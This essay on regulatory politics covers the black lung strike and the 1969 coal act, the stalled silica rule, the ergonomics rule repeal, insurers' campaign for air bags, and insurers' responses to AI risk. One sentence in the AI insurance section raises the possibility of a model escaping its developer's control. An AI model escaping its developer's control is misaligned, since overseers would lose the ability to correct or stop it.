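The miners already had a union, the United Mine Workers of America. From 1942 to 1968, they asked it at its national conventions to campaign for compensation, but its leaders ignored or sidetracked them. Smith (2020), in *Digging Our Own Graves*, describes a pact after the Second World War in which the union let the larger mine operators bring in machinery unimpeded. An article on the history site Bunk adds that the industry's payments into the union's pension plan depended on the union's ability to limit strikes. Union leaders therefore had a stake in steady production, while their members breathed the dust. Olson expected unions to lobby on matters close to their bargaining work, but this union did not lobby for compensation, which was closely tied to that work.

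On November 20, 1968, an explosion at Consolidation Coal's No. 9 mine near Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 men. Tony Boyle, the union's president, went to the mine and told reporters that its owner was "one of the better companies" for cooperation on safety. *Black Is the Color*, a 1970 Harvard Crimson article, recounts that millions of people saw this on television, along with the widows and old miners gasping for breath. Ken Hechler, a West Virginia congressman at the time who took the miners' side, writes in *Tony Boyle* (2024) that the remark infuriated them.

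The following month, a small group of miners formed the Black Lung Association. They had help from three doctors, who toured the coalfields to explain the disease, and from volunteers in the federal anti-poverty programme. They also hired a lawyer to oversee drafting of a compensation bill. Nyden reports in *Rank-and-File Rebellions in the Coalfields, 1964-80* that a union district president ordered local branches not to give the association money and warned that miners who joined it could be expelled. Some county medical societies attacked the doctors. Another doctor opposed the bill, and when a state senator asked him how much the operators were paying him to testify, he replied that he had "not been paid near enough".

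The strike began on February 18, 1969, while the bill was stuck in the state legislature. At a mine in Raleigh County, a miner emptied the water from his lunch pail, a traditional signal to stop work, and the whole shift walked out. Fourteen nearby mines closed the next day. Within a week 30,000 men were on strike, and by March 5 it was 40,000 of the state's 43,000 miners. Hundreds of miners crowded into the state capitol, some with signs that read "No Law. No Coal." The strike was illegal and had no union approval.

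A committee produced a weak bill on February 26, and the lower house passed a stronger one two days later by 94 votes to 1. The state senate weakened it again, but both houses approved a version close to the stronger bill on March 8. The miners stayed on strike until the governor signed it four days later. The law set dust standards and created a state fund for miners with the disease.

### Why miners could organise

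Olson's free-rider problem applies to strikes as well as to lobbying, because one miner among 40,000 makes almost no difference to a strike but loses his wages by joining it. Coalfield communities got around this with a custom that union miners did not cross a picket line or go underground after a colleague had poured out his water. Anyone who broke the custom risked being shunned or even assaulted by his neighbours. It worked much like the compulsory membership that Olson thought most unions needed, except that the miners enforced it themselves and could use it against their own leaders.

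Such pressure works best where people live and work together. In McDowell County, in the southern coalfields, mining provided 68 percent of all jobs and 79 percent of all wages in 1970. A miner's neighbours and relatives were likely to work for the same few companies and to know someone with the same disease, so they already knew what they had in common.

According to the encyclopedia entry *Kerr–Siegel hypothesis*, Clark Kerr and Abraham Siegel argued in 1954 that isolated, close-knit groups with unpleasant jobs, such as miners, sailors and dockworkers, strike more often than others. Strike records from British coal mines between the wars support this only weakly, since a mine's surroundings explained little of the variation in strikes. Isolation also cannot explain why West Virginia's miners struck over black lung in 1969, because they had lived in isolated towns for decades without doing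 so. By 1969 they also had doctors who could name the disease, a bill to demand and a union president many no longer trusted.

### The federal act

President Lyndon Johnson's administration proposed a coal mine safety bill in 1968, but Congress had not passed it when he left office. After the Farmington disaster, Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia told colleagues that it had made Congress certain to consider new proposals, according to the Byrd Center's *Senator Byrd's Fight for WV Coal Miners*. The Senate passed a bill unanimously and the House by 389 votes to 4, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2013). The House approved the final compromise by 333 to 12, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. President Richard Nixon reluctantly signed it on December 30, 1969. Nyden thinks the threat of a larger strike across several states helped persuade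 Congress.

The Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969 required four inspections a year at underground mines, two at surface mines, and fines for every violation. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which now enforces the law, also lists criminal penalties for deliberate violations and a right for miners to request an inspection in *1969 Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act Passed*. The act limited dust and provided benefits to miners disabled by black lung and to widows.

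Operators did not have to pay for most of those benefits. The programme's cost approached $1 billion a year after Congress loosened eligibility in 1972, and e-WV reports that federal taxpayers seem to have paid most of it into the 1980s, despite a tax on coal. A large part of the miners' victory fits Wilson's client politics, because the cost was spread over all taxpayers. Operators had less reason to fight the benefits, which may help to explain the lopsided votes. The dust limits, by contrast, imposed costs on the mines.

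### The silica rule

The dust limits worked for about three decades. *A Scourge Returns* (Arnold, 2016) reports that black lung affected around a third of miners with more than 25 years underground in the early 1970s, and that by the 1990s it seemed to be disappearing. KFF Health News' *Black Lung Disease Remains a Threat* puts the lowest rate at under one in ten, in 1999. Among veteran miners in central Appalachia, the rate had risen to one in five by 2018 and almost one in three by August 2026. As the easier seams run out, miners cut through more sandstone, which releases silica, a dust that federal researchers consider about 20 times as toxic as coal dust.

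Barab, a former federal workplace-safety official, notes that government scientists recommended a lower silica limit about half a century before MSHA adopted one. In April 2024, MSHA's *Lowering Miners’ Exposure to Respirable Crystalline Silica and Improving Respiratory Protection* set a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air for all mines, half the old limit. Most other industries had had the 50-microgram limit since 2016, according to Safety+Health's *MSHA to ‘reconsider’ rule on protecting miners from silica exposure*. Coal mines had until April 2025 to comply, and other mines until April 2026.

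The rule would have cost the coal industry little. *Who Pays the Price?* (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline, 2026) cites a projected cost of $8.2 million a year. American mines produce roughly 500 million tons of coal a year, so the cost would be less than two cents a ton.

But MSHA wrote one rule for every mine, which protected more workers but also drew more opponents. The rule covered quarries and other mines whose owners had no part in the black lung dispute, and the court challenge came from their trade associations. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s DOL Open to Revising Embattled Biden-Era Silica Rule* (2025) names the National Stone, Sand and Gravel Association and the Sorptive Minerals Institute, whose members mine the clay used in cat litter.

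The Trump administration paused enforcement in April 2025, and a federal appeals court then suspended the compliance deadlines while it considered the case. In April 2026, MSHA indefinitely postponed the remaining changes for metal and other non-coal mines. Bradley (2026), in *Delay Of Silica Rule Amendments, Pending Judicial Review*, regards the postponement notice as a formality acknowledging the court's order. The old standards still apply, so the stricter limit has never taken full effect.

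On November 10, 2026, MSHA proposed a replacement. Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA Proposes Changes to 2024 Silica Dust Rule for Mines* (2026) reports that it would keep the 50-microgram limit. The proposal would change how violations are detected and penalized. According to WKYU's *Federal mine regulators move to loosen a major black lung safety rule* (2026), operators could decide how often to test, instead of testing every quarter. MSHA would fine them only when its own samples were at least 21 percent over the limit, or about 60 micrograms. New miners outside coal would no longer get a required medical examination, and the cat-litter mines would be fully exempt.

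Sisk, in *Black Lung Activists Hope That 'Reforms Are Imminent'*, cites an Appalachian Citizens' Law Center analysis that found MSHA was sampling only half of active coal mines for silica. Under the proposal, a mine that MSHA did not sample would face no fine for excess silica, whatever its own tests found. The proposal shows how an industry can publicly accept a limit and still gain from changes to the technical provisions, which few voters will read.

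MSHA estimates that less testing and fewer medical examinations would save operators $28.7 million a year, more than 90 percent of it outside coal mining. The Labor Department describes the changes as practical improvements that would protect miners better. The National Mining Association says it supports stricter limits and that the proposal appears to address many of its long-standing concerns. Miners' groups have promised to fight the proposal. MSHA has scheduled a virtual hearing for December 15, 2026, and will take written comments for 60 days after formal publication.

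The miners have the same concentrated interest as in 1969, but they have lost much of their power to act on it. Back then, they could stop nearly all of West Virginia's coal production to get legislators' attention. Smith reports that miners in southern West Virginia, once a union stronghold, now work without a union. Gary Hairston, a retired miner who leads the National Black Lung Association, regularly lobbies legislators about benefits and working conditions, but told KFF Health News that he rarely gets to see them in person.

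### The ergonomics rule

Ergonomics is the practice of fitting a job to the worker's body. Lifting patients, cutting meat or typing all day can injure muscles, tendons and nerves. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates most American workplaces outside mining, estimated in the late 1990s that about 600,000 workers a year missed work because of such injuries.

OSHA issued its ergonomics rule on November 14, 2000. It covered about 102 million workers at some six million workplaces and left out construction, farming, shipping and railways. Every covered employer had to tell staff about strain injuries and how to report them. The rule's other duties applied only if a worker reported an injury and the employer found that the job involved enough lifting, repetition or other strain to meet the rule's criteria. The employer then had to analyse the job, reduce the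 hazard and, for up to 90 days, give the worker full pay for light duty or 90 percent of pay for time off.

OSHA estimated that the rule would cost employers $4.5 billion a year and bring $9.1 billion in benefits. The Employment Policy Foundation, a business-backed research group, put the cost above $100 billion, more than twenty times as high. Opponents also argued that scientists did not know how much of a given job was harmful, and that many people hurt their backs at home. The coal industry's allies had used a similar argument about black lung in 1968, when a university medical official suggested that smoking mattered more than dust.

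On OSHA's figures, the benefits averaged about $89 a year for each covered worker, but they were spread unevenly. The agency expected the rule to prevent about 460,000 injuries a year, a benefit of roughly $20,000 per injury, but nobody could tell in advance which workers would avoid one. Nurses, meatpackers and typists had little reason to think of themselves as a group before they were hurt, and they seldom met one another afterwards.

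The costs were also scattered. They averaged about $740 per workplace, and a small business would be unlikely to hire a lobbyist over that amount. But a company with thousands of sites had far more at stake, and United Parcel Service, whose staff lift packages all day, became one of the leading opponents. Smaller employers already belonged to bodies such as the US Chamber of Commerce, which could lobby for them alongside their other work. Workers had the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, which had campaigned for the rule for years, although unions represented only about one in ten private-sector employees by 2000.

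### How delay led to repeal

The rule had taken a decade. Elizabeth Dole, labor secretary under the first President Bush, promised action on strain injuries in 1990. After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, Congress repeatedly used spending bills over the next few years to stop OSHA from issuing a rule. OSHA published its draft only in November 1999.

Long waits are common at OSHA. In *Multiple Challenges Lengthen OSHA's Standard Setting* (2012), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 58 significant OSHA standards from between 1981 and 2010. They took more than seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. The office attributed the delays to growing procedural requirements, changes in the agency's priorities and the high standard of evidence that courts demand. Since presidential elections are held every four years,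 a typical standard has to survive at least one before it is finished.

The ergonomics rule was vulnerable to the Congressional Review Act of 1996 because it was issued late. The act lets Congress cancel a new federal rule with a resolution that needs only a simple majority in each chamber and the president's signature. Senators can force a vote within a limited period, debate lasts at most ten hours, and nobody can offer amendments. A president will normally veto a resolution against his own administration's rule. But if an agency submits a rule in roughly the last 60 working days of a congressional session, the next Congress gets a new chance to cancel it, and a new president may be willing to sign.

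George W. Bush took office in January 2001. On March 6, the Senate voted 56 to 44 to cancel the ergonomics rule, with all 50 Republicans and six Democrats in favour. The House agreed the next day by 223 to 206, and Bush signed the resolution on March 20. An ordinary bill would probably have failed, because 56 senators could not have ended debate. If OSHA had finished the rule a year earlier, the review period would have expired under President Bill Clinton, who supported the rule. Opponents had failed to block the rule in the 1990s, but by delaying it they made it much easier to repeal.

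After Congress cancels a rule, the act also bars the agency from reissuing it in "substantially the same" form, or issuing a new rule that is substantially the same, unless a later law specifically authorises it. The act does not define the phrase, so an agency that tries a different approach risks working for years on a rule that opponents will call a copy. In 2017 Congress cancelled a Securities and Exchange Commission rule on payments by oil and mining companies to governments. Another law still required the commission to write one, and it issued a less demanding version in 2020. No law required OSHA to regulate ergonomics, and it has never issued another general standard on the subject. It can still cite employers for serious strain hazards, one case at a time, under their general duty to provide a safe workplace.

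The silica rule's opponents could not use this shortcut because it was open to the new Congress only for 2024 rules from August onward, and MSHA had published the silica rule in April. They had to rely on a lawsuit and a new round of rulemaking, and the limit itself has survived so far. Federal mining law also forbids new standards from reducing miners' protection, a safeguard that workers covered by the ergonomics rule lacked. Bloomberg Law's *Biden-Era Silica Rule a Steep Test for Trump Deregulatory Push* (2025) reports that former MSHA officials expect challenges under this provision. Opponents are likely to reply that the rule was suspended and so was not yet protecting anyone.

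### Visible deaths, party control and cost

The 78 deaths at Farmington probably do not fully explain the 1969 act, even though strain injuries, by contrast, rarely kill anyone and never make a dramatic television report. Earlier mine disasters had killed more people and changed less. As e-WV recounts, at least 361 miners died at Monongah, West Virginia, in 1907, and Congress responded with a Bureau of Mines that came to focus on production. After 119 died at West Frankfort, Illinois, in 1951, Congress passed a law so full of loopholes that President Harry Truman denounced it as he signed it. In each case, the operators lobbied effectively to weaken the law.

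The explosion also does not explain why the 1969 act covered a lung disease. Boyle argued that Farmington had little to do with black lung and that the union should concentrate on mine safety. The disaster put mining on Congress's agenda, but the strike probably did more to put dust limits and compensation into the law. Black lung kills slowly and one person at a time, and the silica rule is still not in force even though rates of the disease have reached their highest level in nearly half a century.

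Party control explains the later cases better than the first. Democrats held both chambers in 1969, but the president was a Republican and almost no one in either party voted against the bill. By 2001, the parties disagreed so much about workplace regulation that the change of president made repeal likely as soon as Congress took it up. Party control also explains what happened to the silica rule, which the Biden administration issued and the Trump administration paused. This fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that a president's position mattered more than money. Yet parties respond to organised groups, and the decline of the miners' union may be one reason a Republican administration now risks less by opposing miners.

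Cost is a weaker explanation. The ergonomics rule was expensive even by OSHA's estimate, and six Democrats joined the Republicans in opposing it. But the changes to the silica rule would save operators less than a hundredth of what the ergonomics rule would have cost, and the silica rule has stalled too. Even an inexpensive rule can stall when the companies that pay for it have a trade association and the workers it protects have lost their union.

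Greater attention from voters might not have saved the ergonomics rule either. Washington State adopted its own version in 2000, and its voters repealed it in 2003 by about 53 percent to 47, after a campaign in which builders' groups warned of lost jobs. Workers were a large part of that electorate, and some may have expected to lose more from slower hiring than they would gain from fewer injuries, or may have believed the employers' estimates.

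### Who influences the rules that few people notice

The coal act and the ergonomics rule were unusual in drawing national attention. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied more ordinary rules in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). They examined about 30 rules that OSHA and other federal agencies issued between 1994 and 2001, and the nearly 1,700 comments that people and organisations submitted on them. Coders recorded whether each comment asked for more or less regulation than the draft rule contained, and whether the final rule moved in either direction.

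When business commenters agreed on a direction, the final rule tended to move that way. The researchers found no comparable effect for other commenters. Businesses supplied more than half of the comments overall, and their influence grew with their share.

The sample left out rules with very large numbers of comments, so the result applies to quiet rulemaking and not to fights like the one over ergonomics. The coding recorded the direction of a change but not its importance. An agency might have made some of the changes anyway because it had noticed the same flaws that companies complained about. Companies may also have influenced a draft before publication, which a comparison of drafts with final rules would miss.

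Businesses may gain influence through information. Regulators often depend on companies for technical facts, and a company can overwhelm an agency with detail that only its own experts understand. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) tested part of this idea by counting the evidence in public comments on American AI policy. The researchers gathered 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They removed duplicates from mass campaigns and comments under two pages, which left 2,664. An AI model extracted the sources each comment cited, and the researchers checked its accuracy against a sample they had labelled by hand.

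The table compares other commenters with businesses, for comments of equal length. A figure of 2 means twice as many citations as a business would include. The differences in italics could be due to chance.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 | 8.2 | *1.6* | *1.2* |
| Civil society group | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
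| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | *2.8* |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | *1.1* | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Businesses cited fewer sources of every kind than civil society groups did, and mostly cited websites. They were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work. Just 38 commenters, including companies, universities and civil society groups, made 55 percent of all self-citations. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone offer little evidence that companies capture regulators through superior information.

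The study measures what commenters supplied but not how regulators used it. Many of the 40 proceedings never led to a binding rule, so there was often no outcome to compare. A citation count misses a company's private figures on cost or technical performance, which may matter more to an agency than a dozen published articles. Companies also greatly outnumber universities in other channels, such as lobbying and congressional testimony.

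Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies may describe their own experience while their associations make the legal case. That case can be useful even if the agency rejects it. Alexander Love, whose work they summarise, examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. He argues that agencies often answer comments to defend the rule in court. The gravel and clay producers challenged the silica rule there.

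## Air bags and the insurers who fought for them

American motorists in 1970 were even harder to organise than the nurses and typists whom the ergonomics rule later covered. Almost every adult drove, few expected to crash, and drivers had nothing like a union. Yet new cars sold in the United States have had to carry air bags since the late 1990s. Motor insurers deserve much of the credit. They paid for many of the injuries and already employed lawyers, researchers and lobbyists, but even with their help the rule took nearly three decades.

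### From the first proposal to the 1981 repeal

The government required seat belts in new cars from 1968, but most people did not wear them, so the Department of Transportation turned to passive restraints, which work without the occupant doing anything. An air bag inflates from the dashboard or steering column when a sensor detects a crash. An automatic seat belt is fixed to the door and closes around the occupant. The Supreme Court later reviewed this history in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm*, where White (1983) counts about 60 notices in which the department imposed, amended, withdrew or reimposed the passive restraint requirement.

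The department proposed passive restraints in 1969 and adopted a requirement in 1970. Car makers took their objections to the White House. In April 1971, Ford's chairman, Henry Ford II, and its president, Lee Iacocca, met President Richard Nixon, whose secret taping system recorded the conversation. "Safety has really killed all of our business," Iacocca told him, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Auto Safety*. *The case for some regulation part 2* traces the industry's campaign from the Oval Office to Congress and the Supreme Court.

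In 1972, the department set August 1975 as the deadline for full passive protection. Until then, manufacturers could fit an ignition interlock, which kept a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Most manufacturers chose the interlock, drivers hated it, and Congress banned it in 1974. After another postponement, William Coleman, President Gerald Ford's transportation secretary, suspended the requirement in 1976. He considered passive restraints feasible but expected the public to resist them, so he proposed a trial in up to 500,000 cars. His successor, Brock Adams, dropped the trial within months. Adams's 1977 rule required passive restraints in large cars from the 1982 model year and in all cars by 1984, and let manufacturers choose between air bags and automatic belts.

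The Reagan administration reopened the question in February 1981, less than a month after taking office. The three largest American car makers had lost a record $4 billion the year before, and General Motors urged the White House budget office to eliminate the requirement. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the department's road-safety agency, delayed the rule by a year and then rescinded it in October.

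NHTSA still thought air bags worked. But it had assumed in 1977 that 60 percent of new cars would have them, and manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent. Drivers could easily detach most of these belts and leave them off permanently, so the agency was no longer confident that a rule costing about $1 billion would do much good. The manufacturers had chosen the weakest way to comply, and NHTSA treated their choice as a reason to drop the whole rule.

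### What the delay cost

NHTSA estimated in 1977 that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year, and by 1980 it had lowered the estimate to 9,000 deaths. Both estimates apply once every car on the road has the equipment, which would take well over a decade because people keep old cars. On the lower estimate, each model year built without passive restraints would mean about 9,000 more deaths over the years those cars stayed in use.

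In a 1981 filing sponsored by Allstate, State Farm and three other insurers, the Yale economist William Nordhaus calculated that the 1977 rule would bring net benefits of about $10 billion over four model years, and that delaying its whole schedule by one year would forfeit about $4.5 billion of them. He estimated that relief for large cars alone would save manufacturers at most $52 million in investment, when they needed to invest $80 billion over seven years. He concluded that delay would do almost nothing for the industry's health. The filing is in the record of the Senate Finance Committee's *Tax Credits for Installation of Airbags in Automobiles* (1982).

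Air bags have saved fewer lives than NHTSA's forecasts implied. Automotive Fleet's *An estimated 15000 saved by airbags in last 20 years* gives the government's count as of 2004, although few cars had air bags early in that period. In 2017, when most cars had them, frontal air bags saved about 2,800 lives, according to federal estimates. One reason for the shortfall is that far more people now wear seat belts, which leaves fewer lives for air bags to save. Early air bags also inflated so forcefully that they killed nearly 300 people in low-speed crashes, many of them children. The legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst add that, according to NHTSA's own research, much of the long fall in road death rates would have happened without safety technology.

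### Why insurers wanted safer cars

After a crash, the insurer of the driver at fault usually paid for other people's injuries, though in some states each driver's own insurer paid regardless of fault. Health insurers, life insurers, employers and government programmes covered part of the rest, and families paid the remainder. The manufacturer paid almost nothing unless a court found the car defective.

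Insurers profit from safer cars only for a while. Suppose an insurer charges $300 a year per car, pays $210 in claims, spends $75 on operations and keeps $15. If a safety device cuts claims by $30, the insurer keeps $45 until competitors or state regulators force its premium down. Once profit returns to 5 percent of the premium, the premium is about $268 and the profit $13.40, less than before. If claims instead rise by $30, the insurer loses $15 per car until it can charge more. It then charges about $332 and earns $16.60, if its customers can still afford the policy.

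In the early 1980s, insurers had reason to worry that injury claims would rise before premiums could catch up. The National Association of Independent Insurers, whose 509 members wrote about half of the country's private car insurance, told the Senate Finance Committee that one member's average injury claim had grown by about 30 percent since 1977. It expected smaller, lighter cars to make injuries worse. The association acknowledged "a strong economic interest" in the rule and said that no business wants to sell a product its customers cannot afford.

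Ownership also mattered. State Farm is a mutual company, owned by its policyholders, and USAA, which insured military officers, was a member-owned cooperative. Lower premiums benefit the owners of such companies directly, even if the company takes in less money.

The association estimated that an air bag would add less than $200 to the price of a car and save about $400 in premiums over the car's life, so the rule would pay for itself. For 10 million new cars a year, it would cost about $2 billion and save about $4 billion. The forecast was uncertain, however. Harless and Hoffer (2003), in *Testing for Offsetting Behavior and Adverse Recruitment Among Drivers of Airbag‐Equipped Vehicles*, describe earlier studies in which an industry index of injury claims rose after cars gained driver's air bags. Drivers who felt safer may have taken more risks, or riskier drivers may have chosen those cars.

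Insurance also reduced the free-rider problem. Nordhaus's $10 billion came to less than $70 for each of roughly 150 million drivers, too little to make any of them lobby. Insurance concentrated millions of these small losses in a few hundred companies, whose existing trade associations could lobby for air bags alongside their other work. The industry funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tested cars and compared death rates by size and model. The institute told senators that it did not lobby, but it showed them a ten-minute film about people whose faces had hit windshields and steering wheels.

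Senator John Danforth of Missouri tried to overcome the car industry's opposition to air bags with tax incentives. He reasoned that air bags would benefit insurers and the government, which spent $6 billion a year on crash victims, while the car industry would lose. His 1981 bill, which Congress never passed, would have given manufacturers a $300 tax credit for each American-made car with an air bag and taxed each new car without one by $300. Danforth expected the government to save $3.8 billion a year in medical and other costs, more than the credits would cost it. Robert McDermott, USAA's chief executive, testified in favour, although he had told reporters earlier that month that his company was not seeking direct government intervention.

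### The State Farm decision

State Farm and the insurers' association challenged the rescission in court. They won in a federal appeals court in 1982, and in June 1983 the Supreme Court agreed that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily.

All nine justices faulted NHTSA for ignoring an obvious alternative. If detachable belts were the problem, it could have disallowed them and required air bags, but it never discussed that option. Five justices also thought it had dismissed detachable automatic belts too quickly. A driver has to buckle an ordinary belt on every trip, but an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until somebody detaches it. Laziness would therefore lead people to leave it attached, at least if they already wore belts sometimes.

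White held that an agency withdrawing a rule must examine the evidence and give a reasoned explanation for the change. The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA without ordering anyone to install air bags. ACOEL, an association of environmental lawyers, quotes the Court's remark that the car industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag and lost."

By suing, insurers moved the dispute to the courts, where car makers' access to the White House mattered much less. The decision has protected other safety rules from abrupt repeal by agencies ever since. It does not bind Congress, which did not have to give reasons when it cancelled the ergonomics rule in 2001.

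### How car makers came to lobby for seat belt laws

After the case came back to the Transportation Department, Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a new rule on July 11, 1984, that again let manufacturers choose between air bags and automatic belts. According to the Justice Department, the requirement would phase in over four years starting in September 1986 and cover every new car from September 1989. But under the notice in the Federal Register (1984), it would lapse if states with two-thirds of the country's population passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts.

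Only about 13 percent of Americans wore belts at the time, so the condition had a safety rationale. It also gave car makers a way to avoid the rule. Cars already had belts, so a law requiring people to wear them would cost manufacturers nothing. In Wilson's terms, the condition let car makers replace a rule whose costs were concentrated on them with one whose costs were spread across all drivers.

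General Motors lobbied for belt laws in dozens of states. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, in *GM Seat Belt Drive Merely a Smoke Screen to Kill Air Bags*, called the campaign an attempt to kill the federal rule and said GM had opposed mandatory three-point belts in the 1960s. Iacocca, by then head of Chrysler, pressed state legislators in person. State Farm also sued over the new rule, but an appeals court left it in place in September 1986.

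Many states passed belt laws, but a law counted towards the threshold only if it met federal criteria, including a minimum fine of $25. Missouri's law, which LSU Law cites as a weak one, set a $5 penalty and didn't let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. Qualifying laws never covered two-thirds of the population, and the passive-restraint rule took effect.

The car makers' lobbying to avoid an air bag rule may have saved more lives than air bags did. Automotive Fleet reports that belt use had reached 79 percent by 2004, and by federal estimates belts saved about 15,000 lives in 2017, more than five times as many as frontal air bags. Police enforcement and public campaigns deserve part of the credit, and some states would have acted anyway, but the public still gained from the lobbying.

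Insurers also helped create a market for air bags. Travelers bought 1,450 Ford Tempos with air bags for its own fleet, and a New York law required insurers to give drivers with automatic restraints a discount, which averaged $86 a year. By 1990, Chrysler had made driver's air bags standard in its American-built cars. Manufacturers were already advertising air bags when Congress passed a law in 1991 that required them and no longer accepted automatic belts as a substitute. Kratzke (1995), in *Regulatory History of Automatic Crash Protection in FMVSS 208*, gives 1998 as the deadline for having them in all new passenger cars and light trucks.

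### What insurers have done about AI

Insurers already bear some of the losses from AI. If a company's chatbot defames someone, the company's general liability policy may cover the claim because nothing in the policy excludes AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports an estimate that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI is silent. The estimate comes from a report that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which arranges AI insurance, wrote with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Some people in the industry dismissed the warning as a sales pitch.

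Many insurers have responded by preparing to exclude AI. In January 2026, the body that writes standard wording for most American commercial insurers published forms that remove cover for harm from generative AI. By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A much broader exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley denies any claim that arises from the use, deployment or development of AI by anyone, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*.

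A filing permits an insurer to use an exclusion, but the insurer may never use it. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told regulators it had no plans to apply its exclusions immediately. RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026) found that some insurers exclude AI, some cover it explicitly and others don't mention it in their policies.

Motor insurers could not exclude crashes from their policies, because crash cover is the product they sell and most states require drivers to buy it. They could contain their losses only by raising premiums or making crashes less harmful. A general insurer that fears AI losses can exclude them at the next renewal, which costs far less than a decade of lobbying and litigation. The losses then fall on the businesses that use AI. Those businesses may demand safer products or contractual guarantees from developers, but they would have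 to organise from scratch to lobby for a rule.

Other insurers sell AI cover, but in small amounts. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. The largest AI companies want billions of dollars of cover, but George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that cover on that scale does not exist. According to Semafor, OpenAI had secured as much as $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, although accounts of the figure differed. Anthropic was to use its own funds to pay part of a $1.5 billion settlement with authors.

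Insurers that do offer cover have a reason to inspect what they insure. They often run simulations to measure how frequently a model makes mistakes, which Hindustan Times likens to an audit. These tests give developers some incentive to reduce common errors. But a test for a $50 million policy against wrong answers may reveal little about whether a model could escape its developer's control or help someone make a weapon.

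Some industry officials have asked the federal government for a liability backstop, under which taxpayers would cover losses above a certain level. Unless the government attached safety conditions, this would protect companies from the cost of a catastrophe without making one less likely. Insurers have so far responded to AI mainly by changing their contracts, and they have not campaigned for rules to prevent AI catastrophes the way they campaigned for air bags.

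### When losses are too large to insure

Insurers spread risk across customers much as an index fund spreads it across companies. That works for car crashes, which mostly happen independently, but not if a million businesses use the same AI model and a single flaw harms them all at once. AI Central reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company but worries about this kind of simultaneous failure.

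When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it warned that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the filing.

Insurers also gain less from a safety rule when they cover less of the damage. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage. Suppose insurers covered $300 million of that, and a rule cut the annual chance of a catastrophe from 1 percent to half a percent. The rule would prevent $500 million in expected damage each year but save insurers only $1.5 million, which would not pay for much lobbying. Insurers' true share may be considerably larger because of silent cover, but each exclusion they apply reduces that cover.

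A legal cap on liability would have a similar effect. If a developer never owed more than $1 billion, its insurer would pay the same for a $100 billion disaster as for a $1 billion one, and would gain nothing from a rule that made the worst outcomes less severe. But insurers may be more willing to offer cover at all if a cap limits how much they could lose. The United States has limited liability for nuclear accidents since 1957 partly for this reason. Even without a cap, a developer cannot pay out more than it owns. Bloomberg Law points out that insurance may become largely irrelevant if AI harms civilisation as a whole. Large insurers also invest their premiums across the economy, so like other universal owners they have an interest in preventing catastrophe but only a weak incentive to act on it.

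A government could create a payer by law. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes that developers of the most general AI models carry large amounts of insurance against specific catastrophic risks. It would bar them from meeting the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer owned by the developer, because the developer would be checking its own safety with only its own money at stake. Outside insurers with billions at stake would have a reason to demand precautions and perhaps to lobby for them. They might also lobby against the mandate if they could not price the risk. According to the paper, governments would need to design a backstop very carefully.

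Insurers have a more immediate interest in incident reports. EconoFact notes that insurers lack reliable data for predicting large AI losses. In 1982, motor insurers could use claims records from ten companies to show which cars injured people most often. A law requiring developers to report serious failures would start a comparable record for AI, and insurers could support it because of the ordinary losses they already cover.

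## The failed attempt to regulate derivatives in 1998

Motor insurers fought for air bags because they paid for car crashes every day, but financial crises are so rare that no company regularly pays for them. In May 1998, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), an American regulator, asked the public whether to write new rules for privately traded derivatives, a fast-growing kind of financial contract. Three agencies more powerful than the CFTC objected the same day. Five months later, Congress barred the CFTC from acting, and in 2000 it exempted most of these contracts from regulation. The contracts later contributed to the financial crisis of 2008, although experts disagree about how much.

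### What over-the-counter derivatives are

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, the price of oil or a company's ability to repay its debts. Suppose a company has a $10 million loan whose interest rate follows the market, now 6 percent, and worries that the rate will rise. It can agree with a bank to pay a fixed 6 percent on $10 million and receive the market rate in return. If the market rate rises to 8 percent, the bank pays the company the difference of $200,000 a year, which covers the extra interest on the loan. Traders call this contract a swap, and the $10 million used to calculate the payments is its notional amount, which the company and the bank never exchange.

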